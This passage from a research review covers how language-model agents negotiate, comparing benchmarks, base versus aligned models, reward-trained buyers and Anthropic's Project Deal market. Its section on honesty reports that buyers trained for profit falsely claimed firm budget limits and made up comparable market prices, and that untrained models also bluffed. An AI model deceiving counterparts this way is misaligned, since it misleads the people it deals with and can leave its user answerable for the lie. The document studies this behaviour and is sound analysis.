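Llama 3.1 70B's choices achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, while always choosing the best reply to the belief that the probe found would have achieved more than 97%. Sobotka and colleagues report that the best reply would have earned more in about 95% of games. That figure overstates how common mistakes were, because a model that picks the right action with a probability of 0.99 still earns slightly less on average than one that always picks it.

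The models' preference for the letter A explains part of the shortfall. Writing the inferred belief into the prompt made them choose B more often when B was the best reply. Changing the games' stories made less difference. The probes still beat the models' own statements when the two-action games were recast as financial decisions and the word game as a search for a corporate spy. The newer GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted on its beliefs with two actions, but the gap between belief and action reappeared with three.

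*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a current model, Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes failed to act on information about its own payoff. In one negotiation, it accepted a price of $55 for an item worth $41.40 to it, even though it calculated the $13.60 loss in its private explanation and wrote "reject instead". The model tried to accept a loss in 13 of 270 negotiations, and in 11 of them its own explanation recommended refusing. The answer format put the decision before the reasoning, so the model probably chose before it calculated the loss. Putting the reasoning first would test this.

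### A counterpart with a known script

When two language models reach a bad deal, either could be at fault. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by replacing one model with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the model and the program negotiate a single price. The program has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance.

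The program never accepts a loss. Otherwise, it is more likely to accept when the offer is better, when it is more urgent and when the deadline is closer. If it makes a counteroffer, its next price is

last price − λ × (last price − reservation price) + a random error,

where λ depends mainly on its urgency and stance. A seller with a reservation price of $60 that last asked for $100 would ask for $90 if λ were 0.25 and the error zero, and for $82.50 after that. GPT-5.2 turns each move into a message, but can't change the move.

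All 13 agents played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no bargaining range. Because the counterpart followed the same script each time, differences in results come from the agents. In the next table, belief error is the average of the agent's errors about the reservation price, urgency and stance, where 0 is perfect. A serious violation is an invalid action, or an offer outside the permitted prices or beyond the agent's own limit.

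| Agent | Deals closed when possible | Share of surplus per deal | Belief error | Negotiations with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 0.222 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64% | 0.260 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 63% | 0.228 | 0.6% |
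| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 61% | 0.237 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61% | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 61% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 54% | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 39% | none | 0% |

The fixed rule concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It closed almost every possible deal, so a high deal rate is no sign of skill. Doubao closed more deals than any other language model but took little more than half of the surplus in them. When no deal was possible, the only mistaken agreement was one by Qwen3.6-Plus in 600 negotiations.

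More accurate beliefs didn't go with better deals either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least, yet Gemini took more per deal than Grok. This is weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action than it seems, because only one of the three beliefs is about payoffs, and errors about stance made up most of the total error.

The counterpart's messages provide a sharper test. In some versions, the messages gave honest clues to its stance, which should have helped the agents, and in others they gave almost none. The clues never affected the counterpart's prices, so an agent that ignored them would have lost nothing. All 13 agents took less of the surplus when the clues were present, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

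In a further test, the researchers gave agents information about the counterpart's hidden traits. One version supplied the correct probabilities for those traits, based on the negotiation so far. Another revealed the traits themselves, including the reservation price. The table shows how much of the gap between each agent and a near-optimal reference program this information closed.

| Agent | Closed by correct probabilities | Closed further by the truth | Left over |
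|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Once Opus 4.7 knew the other side's payoffs, it did better than the reference, which is only approximate. GPT-4o mini hardly improved, so its main problem was using information. The middle column may partly reflect poor decisions under uncertainty, but it also includes the value of facts that no agent could have inferred, and lacking those facts is not an error.

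A scripted counterpart makes errors easier to trace, but its designers chose what to reward. Its formulas respond to the agent's prices but not its arguments, so a persuasive agent gets no credit. Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 of the models using price data for 831 Amazon products, and the ranking hardly changed. That test used the same script, so it doesn't show that the ranking would hold against people.

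### When everyone sees everything

Erdogan and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, different amounts of information in three kinds of market. Each model dealt with copies of itself at a low reasoning setting and was told to maximise its own gain.

One market was a double auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The agents knew either how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, or every exact value and cost. The table gives the share of the possible gains that they achieved.

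| Model | With rankings | With exact numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and costs a seller $40. A seller who knows this might ask for $70, and a buyer who knows it might bid $50, so they don't trade. Both would gain from any price between $40 and $80, but each submits only one sealed price, so they can't negotiate. The agents used the payoffs to press for more, and they lost mutually beneficial trades as a result.

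Opus 5.5 behaved very differently when it could haggle. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller exchange up to six messages. A deal scores 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share of the surplus, so an equal split scores 1. When both sides knew the exact numbers, deals between copies of Opus averaged 0.92.

That score is higher for more balanced deals, although the agents were told in the prompt that equality and fairness earned no reward. Delay doesn't reduce either side's payoff, and the side that opens also makes the last offer, since the final message can only be an acceptance or a refusal. With full information, the opener should therefore hold out for nearly everything to maximize its own payoff, whether the limit is two, four or six messages.

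With two messages, GPT-5.1's sellers took 97% of the surplus when they opened and 0.4% when the buyer did, much as theory predicts. With six messages, they took 75% and 33%. Grok 4.7's sellers still took 99% and 17% with six, so Grok scored poorly because it played closest to its payoffs. The other models may prefer equal splits, which shows more in longer conversations, or they may not plan for the last message. A limit of seven messages would help tell these apart because the side that didn't open would make the last offer. An opener that planned ahead would then expect the other side to take most of the surplus, while one that preferred equal splits would bargain as before.

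In the third market, two agents swap goods. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 40 and each Y at 60, while B values each X at 90 and each Y at 10. If A gives two X for two Y, A gains 40 and B gains 160. If A gives one X for two Y, A gains 80 and B gains 70. The second trade doubles A's gain but lowers the total gain from 200 to 150.

Knowing exact values, rather than only rankings, helped some agents make demands of this kind. In markets where B had the better opportunity, GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains rose by 11 percentage points when it played B, while the share of the copy playing A fell by 22.5 points. Across all the two-good markets, the total gains for both sides fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum with Sol. With Claude Sonnet 5, they rose from 72% to 86% because it found better trades, and both sides gained.

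Four of the models also acted as mediators, instructed to maximise the two sides' combined gains. The mediators did best with exact values and came close to the maximum, while direct negotiation in the same markets did better with rankings. The loss in direct negotiation therefore came from the agents' goals, not from an inability to find good trades.

### Whether the results conflict

Informed agents gained little from what they knew in the car negotiations, while those in the auctions pressed so hard that trades collapsed. But the two studies gave agents different information and measured different outcomes. The car agents received a rough ranking of the other side's wishes, not exact payoffs, whereas Opus 5.5's results fell only when it received exact payoffs instead of rankings. Cosentino and colleagues measured whether the informed side gained, while the 64.1% is a total for all six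 traders, who all had the same information.

Erdogan and colleagues showed the exact numbers to only one side in some tests, which are easier to compare with the car study. In auctions with four of the models, the informed side took a larger share of the gains. In two-message bargaining, informing only the seller raised its gain in all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the seller could only accept or refuse, so it had little use for the buyer's limit, and its gain stayed the same or fell in nine of the ten models.

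Agents in these single-price markets could therefore profit from knowing the other side's payoffs, as Opus 4.7 did in TERMS-Bench. An agent that knows the other side's price limit knows how much to demand. A list of priorities is harder to use, because the agent has to build a package of terms from it and defend it over many turns. Information can also improve a deal more when there are more terms to settle. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the number of goods from two to ten, having exact values increased the total for nine of the ten models, much as the lists made the car contracts more efficient.

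Newer models may also be better at using what they know. GPT-4o mini and Opus 4.7 faced the same script, and only Opus made good use of the counterpart's true limit. But Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 didn't take part in the auctions, and Opus 5.5 didn't negotiate over a car, so model age and market form changed together. Running Opus 5.5 through the car negotiation would help separate their effects. If its sellers still gave up their preferred options without getting a better price, the number of terms would be a likelier cause than model age.

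## Base, aligned and payoff-trained models compared

A language model could learn to split evenly or concede early during pretraining, during the later training that aligns it, or from practice at bargaining. Researchers can investigate the source by comparing an aligned model with its base model, or by training an aligned model further on the payoffs of its deals. Comparing models from different developers can't identify the source, because those models differ at every stage of training.

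### Base and aligned versions predicting people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 open base models with their aligned versions by having each model predict 10,050 choices that people had made in multi-round games. About three-fifths of the choices came from GLEE, a collection of economic games in which a person exchanges messages with a language model. The people saw only a name for the model, such as Alice, so they didn't know what they were playing against.

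GLEE contains three games. The bargaining game follows Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, and its instructions present the discount factors as inflation. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one good, and a player who dislikes the offered price can reject it or leave and trade with an outsider named John for no gain. In the persuasion game, which lasts 20 rounds, a seller recommends a product that may be good or bad, and the buyer decides whether to buy it at a fixed price. The remaining choices came from people who played the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes for ten rounds each.

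For every choice, the researchers gave the model the rules, the person's role and the conversation so far. They measured the probability the model assigned to "accept" as its next word, relative to the other permitted answers, and correlated these probabilities with what people did. They counted a comparison only if both versions put at least 80% of their probability on permitted answers and at least one reached a correlation of 0.3. This left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons.

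| Game | Human choices | Base version predicted better | Aligned version predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base version's correlation was higher by a median of 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.11 in the repeated two-choice games. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because base versions still won about five comparisons for every one they lost when both versions received identical text. When the models were asked to predict what a human would do, the aligned versions still lost 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

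Shapira and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries. They treat the 235 comparisons as independent, although 97 of them involve Alibaba's Qwen models. But the base versions also won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Qwen.

Each GLEE game had six adjustable settings, including the discount factors in bargaining, and base versions won more comparisons than they lost at every value of every setting. Their lead was narrow only when the first player's discount factor was 0.8, where they won 10 comparisons and lost 7. The result doesn't depend on one set of payoffs, but it doesn't show that base models follow payoffs more closely. To test that, an experimenter would have to show both versions the same offer at two discount factors. A model that follows its payoffs should be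 more likely to accept at the lower discount factor.

### Where the aligned versions do better

The pattern reverses in the first round of the GLEE games, before the players have any history together.

| Game | First round: base wins, aligned wins | Later rounds: base wins, aligned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32, 61 | 82, 4 |
| Negotiation | 33, 39 | 56, 1 |
| Persuasion | 23, 30 | 31, 8 |

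Only the first-round gap in bargaining is too large to put down to chance, but two other datasets support the reversal. Aligned versions won 57 of 71 comparisons on 2,416 one-shot games with two choices per player, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent.

In the one-shot games, the aligned versions' choices also correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium, at 0.41 on average against 0.28 for the base versions. Because the payoffs differ from game to game, this suggests that alignment makes models respond more to payoffs in games that look like textbook exercises. But the measure is rough, because a third of the games have several equilibria, and for these the researchers used one in which both players randomise. A player's probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the other player's payoffs, not on its own.

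Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment teaches a model how people think one should behave, which differs from how people behave once they have been cheated or refused. They base this on a standard result about training on human ratings. If r is the rating of an answer and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour, then the best policy is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

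Suppose a base model accepts a poor offer 60% of the time and otherwise refuses it. If raters score accepting one point higher than refusing and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by about 7.4, which raises the acceptance rate to 92%. The refusal rate falls from 40% to 8%, even if 40% of people would refuse the offer.

The researchers didn't test this mechanism directly. They can rule out a general loss of ability, since the aligned versions won in some settings. But alignment usually combines imitation of example answers with training on ratings, and comparing the first and last versions can't separate the effects of the two.

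Base models may also do better in later rounds because they are better at continuing a pattern. If a person has defected five times in a row, the prompt contains all five defections, and pretraining teaches a model to continue such sequences. Copying past answers wouldn't help in bargaining or negotiation, because accepting ends the game and so every earlier answer is a refusal. But the prompt also includes the person's own offers, and someone who has just asked for 60 units is unlikely to take 30. Alignment could weaken attention to cues like these rather than a disposition to bargain in a particular way.

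### Predicting people and bargaining well

A model can predict people very well and still bargain poorly. Suppose that in the last round a player can accept 10 units out of 100 or refuse and get nothing, and that 60% of people refuse. The best prediction is then a 0.4 probability of acceptance. An agent that accepted with that probability would earn 4 units on average, while one that always accepted would earn 10. The base models' success at prediction therefore doesn't justify using one to negotiate for a user.

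The same probabilities could still show how the two versions would play, since a model that had to answer at once would accept an offer as often as its probability of "accept" indicates. But the correlation with people's decisions ignores the average level of those probabilities. If people accept two offers and refuse two, a model that gives 0.9 to the accepted offers and 0.7 to the refused ones has a perfect correlation, and so does a model that gives 0.3 and 0.1. Yet the first model would accept most offers, and the second would refuse most.

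This leaves open whether agents become agreeable through alignment, as Albayaydh and Zhao suggest, or through pretraining, as Bergemann and colleagues suggest. Comparing average acceptance rates for the same offers before and after alignment would provide direct evidence, and these rates can be calculated from probabilities the experiment has already generated.

### How training on payoffs works

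Training on payoffs replaces the opinion of a rater with the price of the deal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer in this way. In one of their negotiations, the buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, and the bottle costs the seller $23.24. Neither side knows the other's limit. A completed deal earns the buyer

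reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

At a price of $30, the reward is 26/32.76, or 0.79. At $56 it is zero, the same as for no deal. Offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, every possible deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best by leaving.

The buyer negotiates for the same product eight times, and its messages and offers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. The training program then scores each negotiation against the others:

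advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

In a simplified example with a group of four negotiations, the buyer pays $30, $40 and $56 in three and fails to reach a deal in the fourth. The rewards are 0.79, 0.49, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The $30 negotiation has an advantage of 1.4, the $40 one 0.5, and the other two −0.95 each. The program adjusts the model to make everything the buyer wrote in the $30 negotiation more likely, and everything it wrote in the $56 and failed negotiations less likely. It repeats this for 60 steps with 64 products per step, for a total of about 31,000 negotiations.

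### A buyer trained on Amazon products

The trained buyer began as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had already aligned, and a fixed copy of the same model played the seller. Liu and colleagues trained on 802 Amazon products and held back 128 for testing. The table gives results on those 128, first against the kind of seller used in training and then against GPT-5.4, which was not used in training.

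| Buyer | Qwen seller: average reward, deals closed | GPT-5.4 seller: average reward, deals closed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01, 73.4% | −0.27, 60.5% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77, 92.0% | 0.41, 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning at length | 0.40, 91.8% | 0.18, 91.4% |

The buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals with the Qwen seller rose from 24% to 84%. The improvement carried over to new goods and a stronger opponent, so the buyer hadn't just memorised prices or exploited a quirk of one seller. Against GPT-5.4, it closed far fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, but it got better prices, which more than made up for the missed deals.

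Before training, the buyer's opening offers were close to its budget. They fell during the first 12 training steps, and between steps 12 and 20 they fell so low that sellers often refused to deal. The buyer then opened a little higher. After step 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time it kept closing about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the buyer's growing skill at persuasion.

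The printed negotiation over the cologne offers little support for this. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, said $56 was its maximum, and paid that. After training, it offered $10, $25 and then $30. But the seller had said in its first reply that it couldn't go below $30. It then asked for $35 before accepting $30. The buyer may simply have learned which series of offers this seller tends to accept. Repeating the test with numerical offers only, as Liang and Xu did with the supply contract, would show how much the words contribute.

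The researchers also instructed the Qwen seller to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost everything. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.70 against begging, 0.50 against insults and 0.12 against refusals. Before training, all three averages were negative. These results show that the trained buyer doesn't need a polite opponent to earn a positive average reward, but the tests aren't relabellings, because they change how the seller behaves as well as what it says.

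### Imitation before reward

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate how DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with a copy of itself, and then bargained with GPT-4.1 for a reward. The researchers tested the models after each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not bargained with in training. These are the clearest changes in negotiations where a deal could benefit both sides.

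| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share per deal, GPT-4.1 selling | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share per deal, o3-mini selling | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deals closed, GPT-4.1 buying | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deals closed, o3-mini buying | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals, but it did not improve the 14B seller's overall result, because that seller closed far fewer deals. Before training, it closed 97.3% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and took 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, which is 38% across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal. After imitation, it closed only 49.3% of negotiations. Even if it had taken 68% of the surplus in each deal, the highest share the study reports for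 an imitation-trained seller at any price level, it would have earned 34% overall. Reinforcement learning brought its overall share to 40%, slightly above where it started, because it closed nearly every deal at about its original share.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the lost surplus to their reward, in which walking away and accepting a loss both score zero on price, so trying to close a deal seems worthwhile. This explanation fits the negotiations in which no profitable deal existed. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller closed a deal in 4% of them before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

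It is a weaker explanation for the falling share in profitable deals, because the cologne buyer also earned zero for walking away and its share more than tripled. Other differences between the two studies could also matter. GPT-4.1 is probably a harder opponent than a Qwen copy. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in Bergemann's reward were for valid commands and consistent offers. Bergemann's training also penalised the models for moving far from what they had learned by imitation, and Liu's did not.

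Training by imitation can also make an agent more likely to give away too much. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe SocialRL, a method for training agents to represent a user, and apply it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct in six tasks, including the camping game described earlier. Without further training, the agent gave away too much in 17.3% of camping games, compared with 29.4% for an agent trained by imitation and 13.6% for one trained by reinforcement learning.

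The 13.6% comes from an agent that skipped the imitation stage, so reinforcement learning was not reversing the harm done by imitation here. The gain over the untrained agent is also modest, with the camping score rising from 0.476 to 0.503 on the study's scale from 0 to 1.

Imitation made Bergemann's models hold out for more but made SocialRL's camper concede more, so imitation alone doesn't determine how hard a model bargains. DeepSeek-R1's prompt recommended aggressive openings and slow concessions, and a model that copies the resulting transcripts should bargain harder than one that copies friendlier ones.

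Hua and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write notes on what the other side wanted and how it would respond to GPT-5.2's next move. Asking the 4B model to do the same without training lowered its average score in four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it to imitate GPT-5.2's complete notes raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for imitating actions alone. Trained models that predicted the other side's next action more accurately tended to get better deals, but those that named its preferences more accurately did not. Prediction can therefore help a bargainer, provided that it uses the prediction to choose its offer and doesn't simply behave as the other side would.

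### Honesty after training for profit

The trained cologne buyer had a budget of $56, but it told the seller that it was "really tight on budget" and, at $30, that it could "go no higher". The reward depends only on the price, and training reinforces everything written in a profitable negotiation. False claims therefore become more likely whether they helped to lower the price or merely appeared beside a good offer.

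Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B buyer that cut the average price by about 45% of the surplus, and they report that training for profit also made it more dishonest. But models bluff without such training too. The cologne seller, which had no extra training, said it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 bluffed in much the same way when bargaining over a loaf of bread.

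SocialRL's results show that dishonesty can also come from imitation. One of its tasks uses listings from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. Before training, 53% of the buyer's messages mentioned its own target price and 4% mentioned prices elsewhere in the market. After imitation, only 1% mentioned the target price and 30% mentioned market prices. The task supplied no market prices, so the agent had made some of them up. Reinforcement learning then increased talk of final offers and firm limits, which appeared in 13% of messages.

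Some of these changes are more troubling than others. Most users would want a buyer to stop announcing its target price, because that keeps their information private. But inventing a comparable sale deceives the seller, and the user could be held responsible for it. A reward based only on price encourages both behaviors.

An experimenter could test whether the bluffing responds to payoffs by letting the seller check any claim about market prices and fining the buyer $20 for each false one. An agent that follows its payoffs should then stop inventing prices, while one that has learned to invent them as part of how buyers talk would carry on.

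### Closer attention to payoffs, or a habit of opening low

An agent may score better after training because it has learned to open low whatever its payoffs are, so better scores don't show that it attends to them more closely. The Craigslist buyer's offers show how such a habit can develop. Hua and colleagues measure these offers relative to the buyer's target and the list price. For a printed example with a target of $209 and a list price of $275, the average offers work out as follows.

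| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Most of the drop in the opening offer came from imitation, so the model first learned to open low by copying. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit, presumably because it earned higher rewards. The cologne buyer learned to open low from rewards alone, so either kind of training can produce the habit.

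Some results do suggest that trained agents attend more closely to payoffs. After training, the cologne buyer exceeded its budget in 0.1% of negotiations over products it had never seen, down from 10.4%. The budget changed each time, so the buyer had to read it to stay within it. In SocialRL's job-interview task, the share of agreements that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39% to about 70%, so the agent got better at protecting a valuable term.

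A calendar task gives more ambiguous evidence. The agent arranges a meeting for a user who prefers some times to others. Training raised the share of games that ended with the user's favourite available time from 16% to 38%. But the other party's preferences are always opposed to the user's, so an agent that had learned only to reject the other side's suggestions, without considering the user's preferences, would also do better.

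Hua and colleagues tested each trained agent on the tasks it hadn't practised. An agent that attends more to payoffs should do better in every task that states them. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 in four of the six tasks. In Marketplace, the agent is always a buyer haggling over a price.

| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job interview | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.301 |
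| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.266 |
| Marketplace | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.371 | 0.268 |
| Job interview | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.594 | 0.373 |
| Calendar | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.540 |

Practice at one price task helped greatly with the other but didn't help with job interviews or calendars. A habit of opening low would explain this. The Marketplace buyer's first offer fell from 96% of its reservation price to 36%, and opening that low will usually work well on Craigslist too. The habit doesn't help with choosing a meeting time, and a rigid opening could hurt in a job interview, where there are five issues to trade.

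The table doesn't rule out that the agents learned something else. Haggling over a price and trading across issues may need different skills, and an agent that reads its payoffs carefully could still lack one of them. Training on one task can also make a small model forget others. Job-interview practice raised the calendar score by 0.07 and the scores for the camping game and for dividing books, hats and balls by about 0.03 each. These gains are some evidence of a more general skill, but a general willingness to ask for more would also help in those tasks.

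Testing a trained buyer on new goods and new opponents can't show whether it opens low out of habit or in response to payoffs, because opening low works as well for a kettle as for cologne. A better test keeps the same buyer but changes the payoffs so that opening low earns less, or changes the labels so that the wording is unfamiliar.

| Change to the cologne negotiation | A buyer that follows its payoffs | A buyer with a fixed habit |
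|---|---|---|
| Another shop sells the same bottle for $26 | won't pay more than $26 | may still pay $30 |
| Each refused offer costs the buyer $8 | opens nearer a price the seller might accept | still opens near $10 |
| The agent becomes the seller | opens high | may still name low prices |
| "Buyer" and "seller" become "Party A" and "Party B" | makes the same offers | may lose the low opening if the word "buyer" triggers it |

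The cologne buyer's budget is exactly 80% of the $70 list price. If the other products have the same ratio, a buyer could learn to calculate its offers from the list price and use the budget only as a ceiling. Changing the budget but not the list price would show which number the buyer bases its offers on.

Liu and colleagues tested new products, a new seller and hostile sellers. Bergemann and colleagues tested a new opponent, and Hua and colleagues tested new scenarios and new tasks. None of these tests changed only the labels, or only the payoffs in a way that made opening low unprofitable.

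Bergemann's team found that imitation made the buyers' results more even across prices. With o3-mini selling, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus on the lowest-value items rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, close to its share on expensive items. They conclude that the model had learned to scale its offers to an item's value rather than remember particular prices. But a more valuable item usually has both a higher market price and a higher reservation price for the buyer, so scaling to either would give this result. Their simulator draws the buyer's reservation price at random around each item's market price, so the existing transcripts could separate the two. If two buyers with different reservation prices for the same bicycle open at the same figure, the offers follow the bicycle's market price.

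The camping game would allow a fuller test with no new training. Each camper's priorities are random, so food is sometimes the agent's most valuable resource and sometimes its least. The difference in how much food it keeps in the two cases is a payoff effect, and any preference for food over firewood at equal priority is a label effect. Training that taught the agent to use its payoffs should increase the payoff effect. If the agent only learned to demand more of everything, it would keep more food in both cases and the payoff effect would stay the same.

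## Agents that trade on behalf of people

Someone who sends an agent to sell a bicycle can choose the model, give it a price and tell it how to bargain, but can't retrain it. How much those instructions change the agent's bargaining is also a test of how strong a trained prior is, since a prior matters much less if a sentence in the prompt can remove it.

### A market for used goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees in San Francisco let copies of Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat platform, without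 consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents made 782 deals across all four markets.

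The mixed markets assigned people to Opus or Haiku at random, so their results allow a fair comparison of the two models. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A broader comparison of prices for the same item across all four markets found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large relative to the median price of $12.

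Opus sold to Haiku for $24.18 on average and to other copies of Opus for $18.63. This $5.55 gap is less reliable than the same-item analysis because the two groups of sales included different goods. In the same-item analysis, Haiku buyers paid an estimated $2.45 more than Opus buyers, so more than half of the gap may come from differences in the goods.

Some of Opus's advantage came from its asking price, before any haggling. It listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. The $20 difference in asking prices accounts for most of the $30 difference in final prices.

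The ruby also shows why responses to payoffs are hard to identify in a real market. Buyers need to be told what the goods are, and a model's training data contains a lot of information about the prices of rubies and bicycles. Opus may have bargained better than Haiku, or it may just have had a more accurate estimate of the market price. Raising the owner's minimum price without changing the description would help separate these explanations.

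### What aggressive instructions changed

The participants wanted different things from their agents. One asked his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the effect of those instructions with the effect of the model. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero.

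| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price the seller gets | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95, allowing for asking price (p = 0.275) |
| Price the buyer pays | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the asking prices they had named in their interviews were also about $26 higher on average, which explains almost all of the difference. The $0.95 that remains after adjusting for asking prices is hard to interpret, because the published method measures a fraction of the gap between the asking price and the minimum price, yet the result is in dollars.

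Telling an agent to be tough made little difference once its owner had set an asking price, which is itself an instruction. It is less clear whether the asking price itself raised the sale price. A high asking price could work as an anchor, or the owner may have had something better to sell.

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence on instructions is weaker. The experimenters assigned models at random, whereas people chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ in other ways. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. The $0.56 difference in what buyers paid (p = 0.778) implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more with aggressive instructions. The data are therefore consistent with aggressive instructions saving buyers as much as having Opus did.

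The agents did follow instructions about style. An employee called Rowan asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his Opus agent stayed in character throughout. When it went looking for a bicycle, it announced that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent, also Opus, suggested about $75 for a worn folding bike, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint, $65. The persona changed nearly every sentence, but the agents still split the difference, as GPT-4 often did when it bargained with itself in NegotiationArena. In another of the markets, a Haiku seller sold the same buyer the bike for $38.

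Other instructions change what counts as a good result. The employee who didn't want his colleagues to see him as a haggler also said he wanted to help people take up hobbies. If his agent accepts $8 for something that could have sold for $12, it may be doing exactly what he asked, even though the sale would count as a loss if judged only by price.

### Mistakes about the person and mistakes in bargaining

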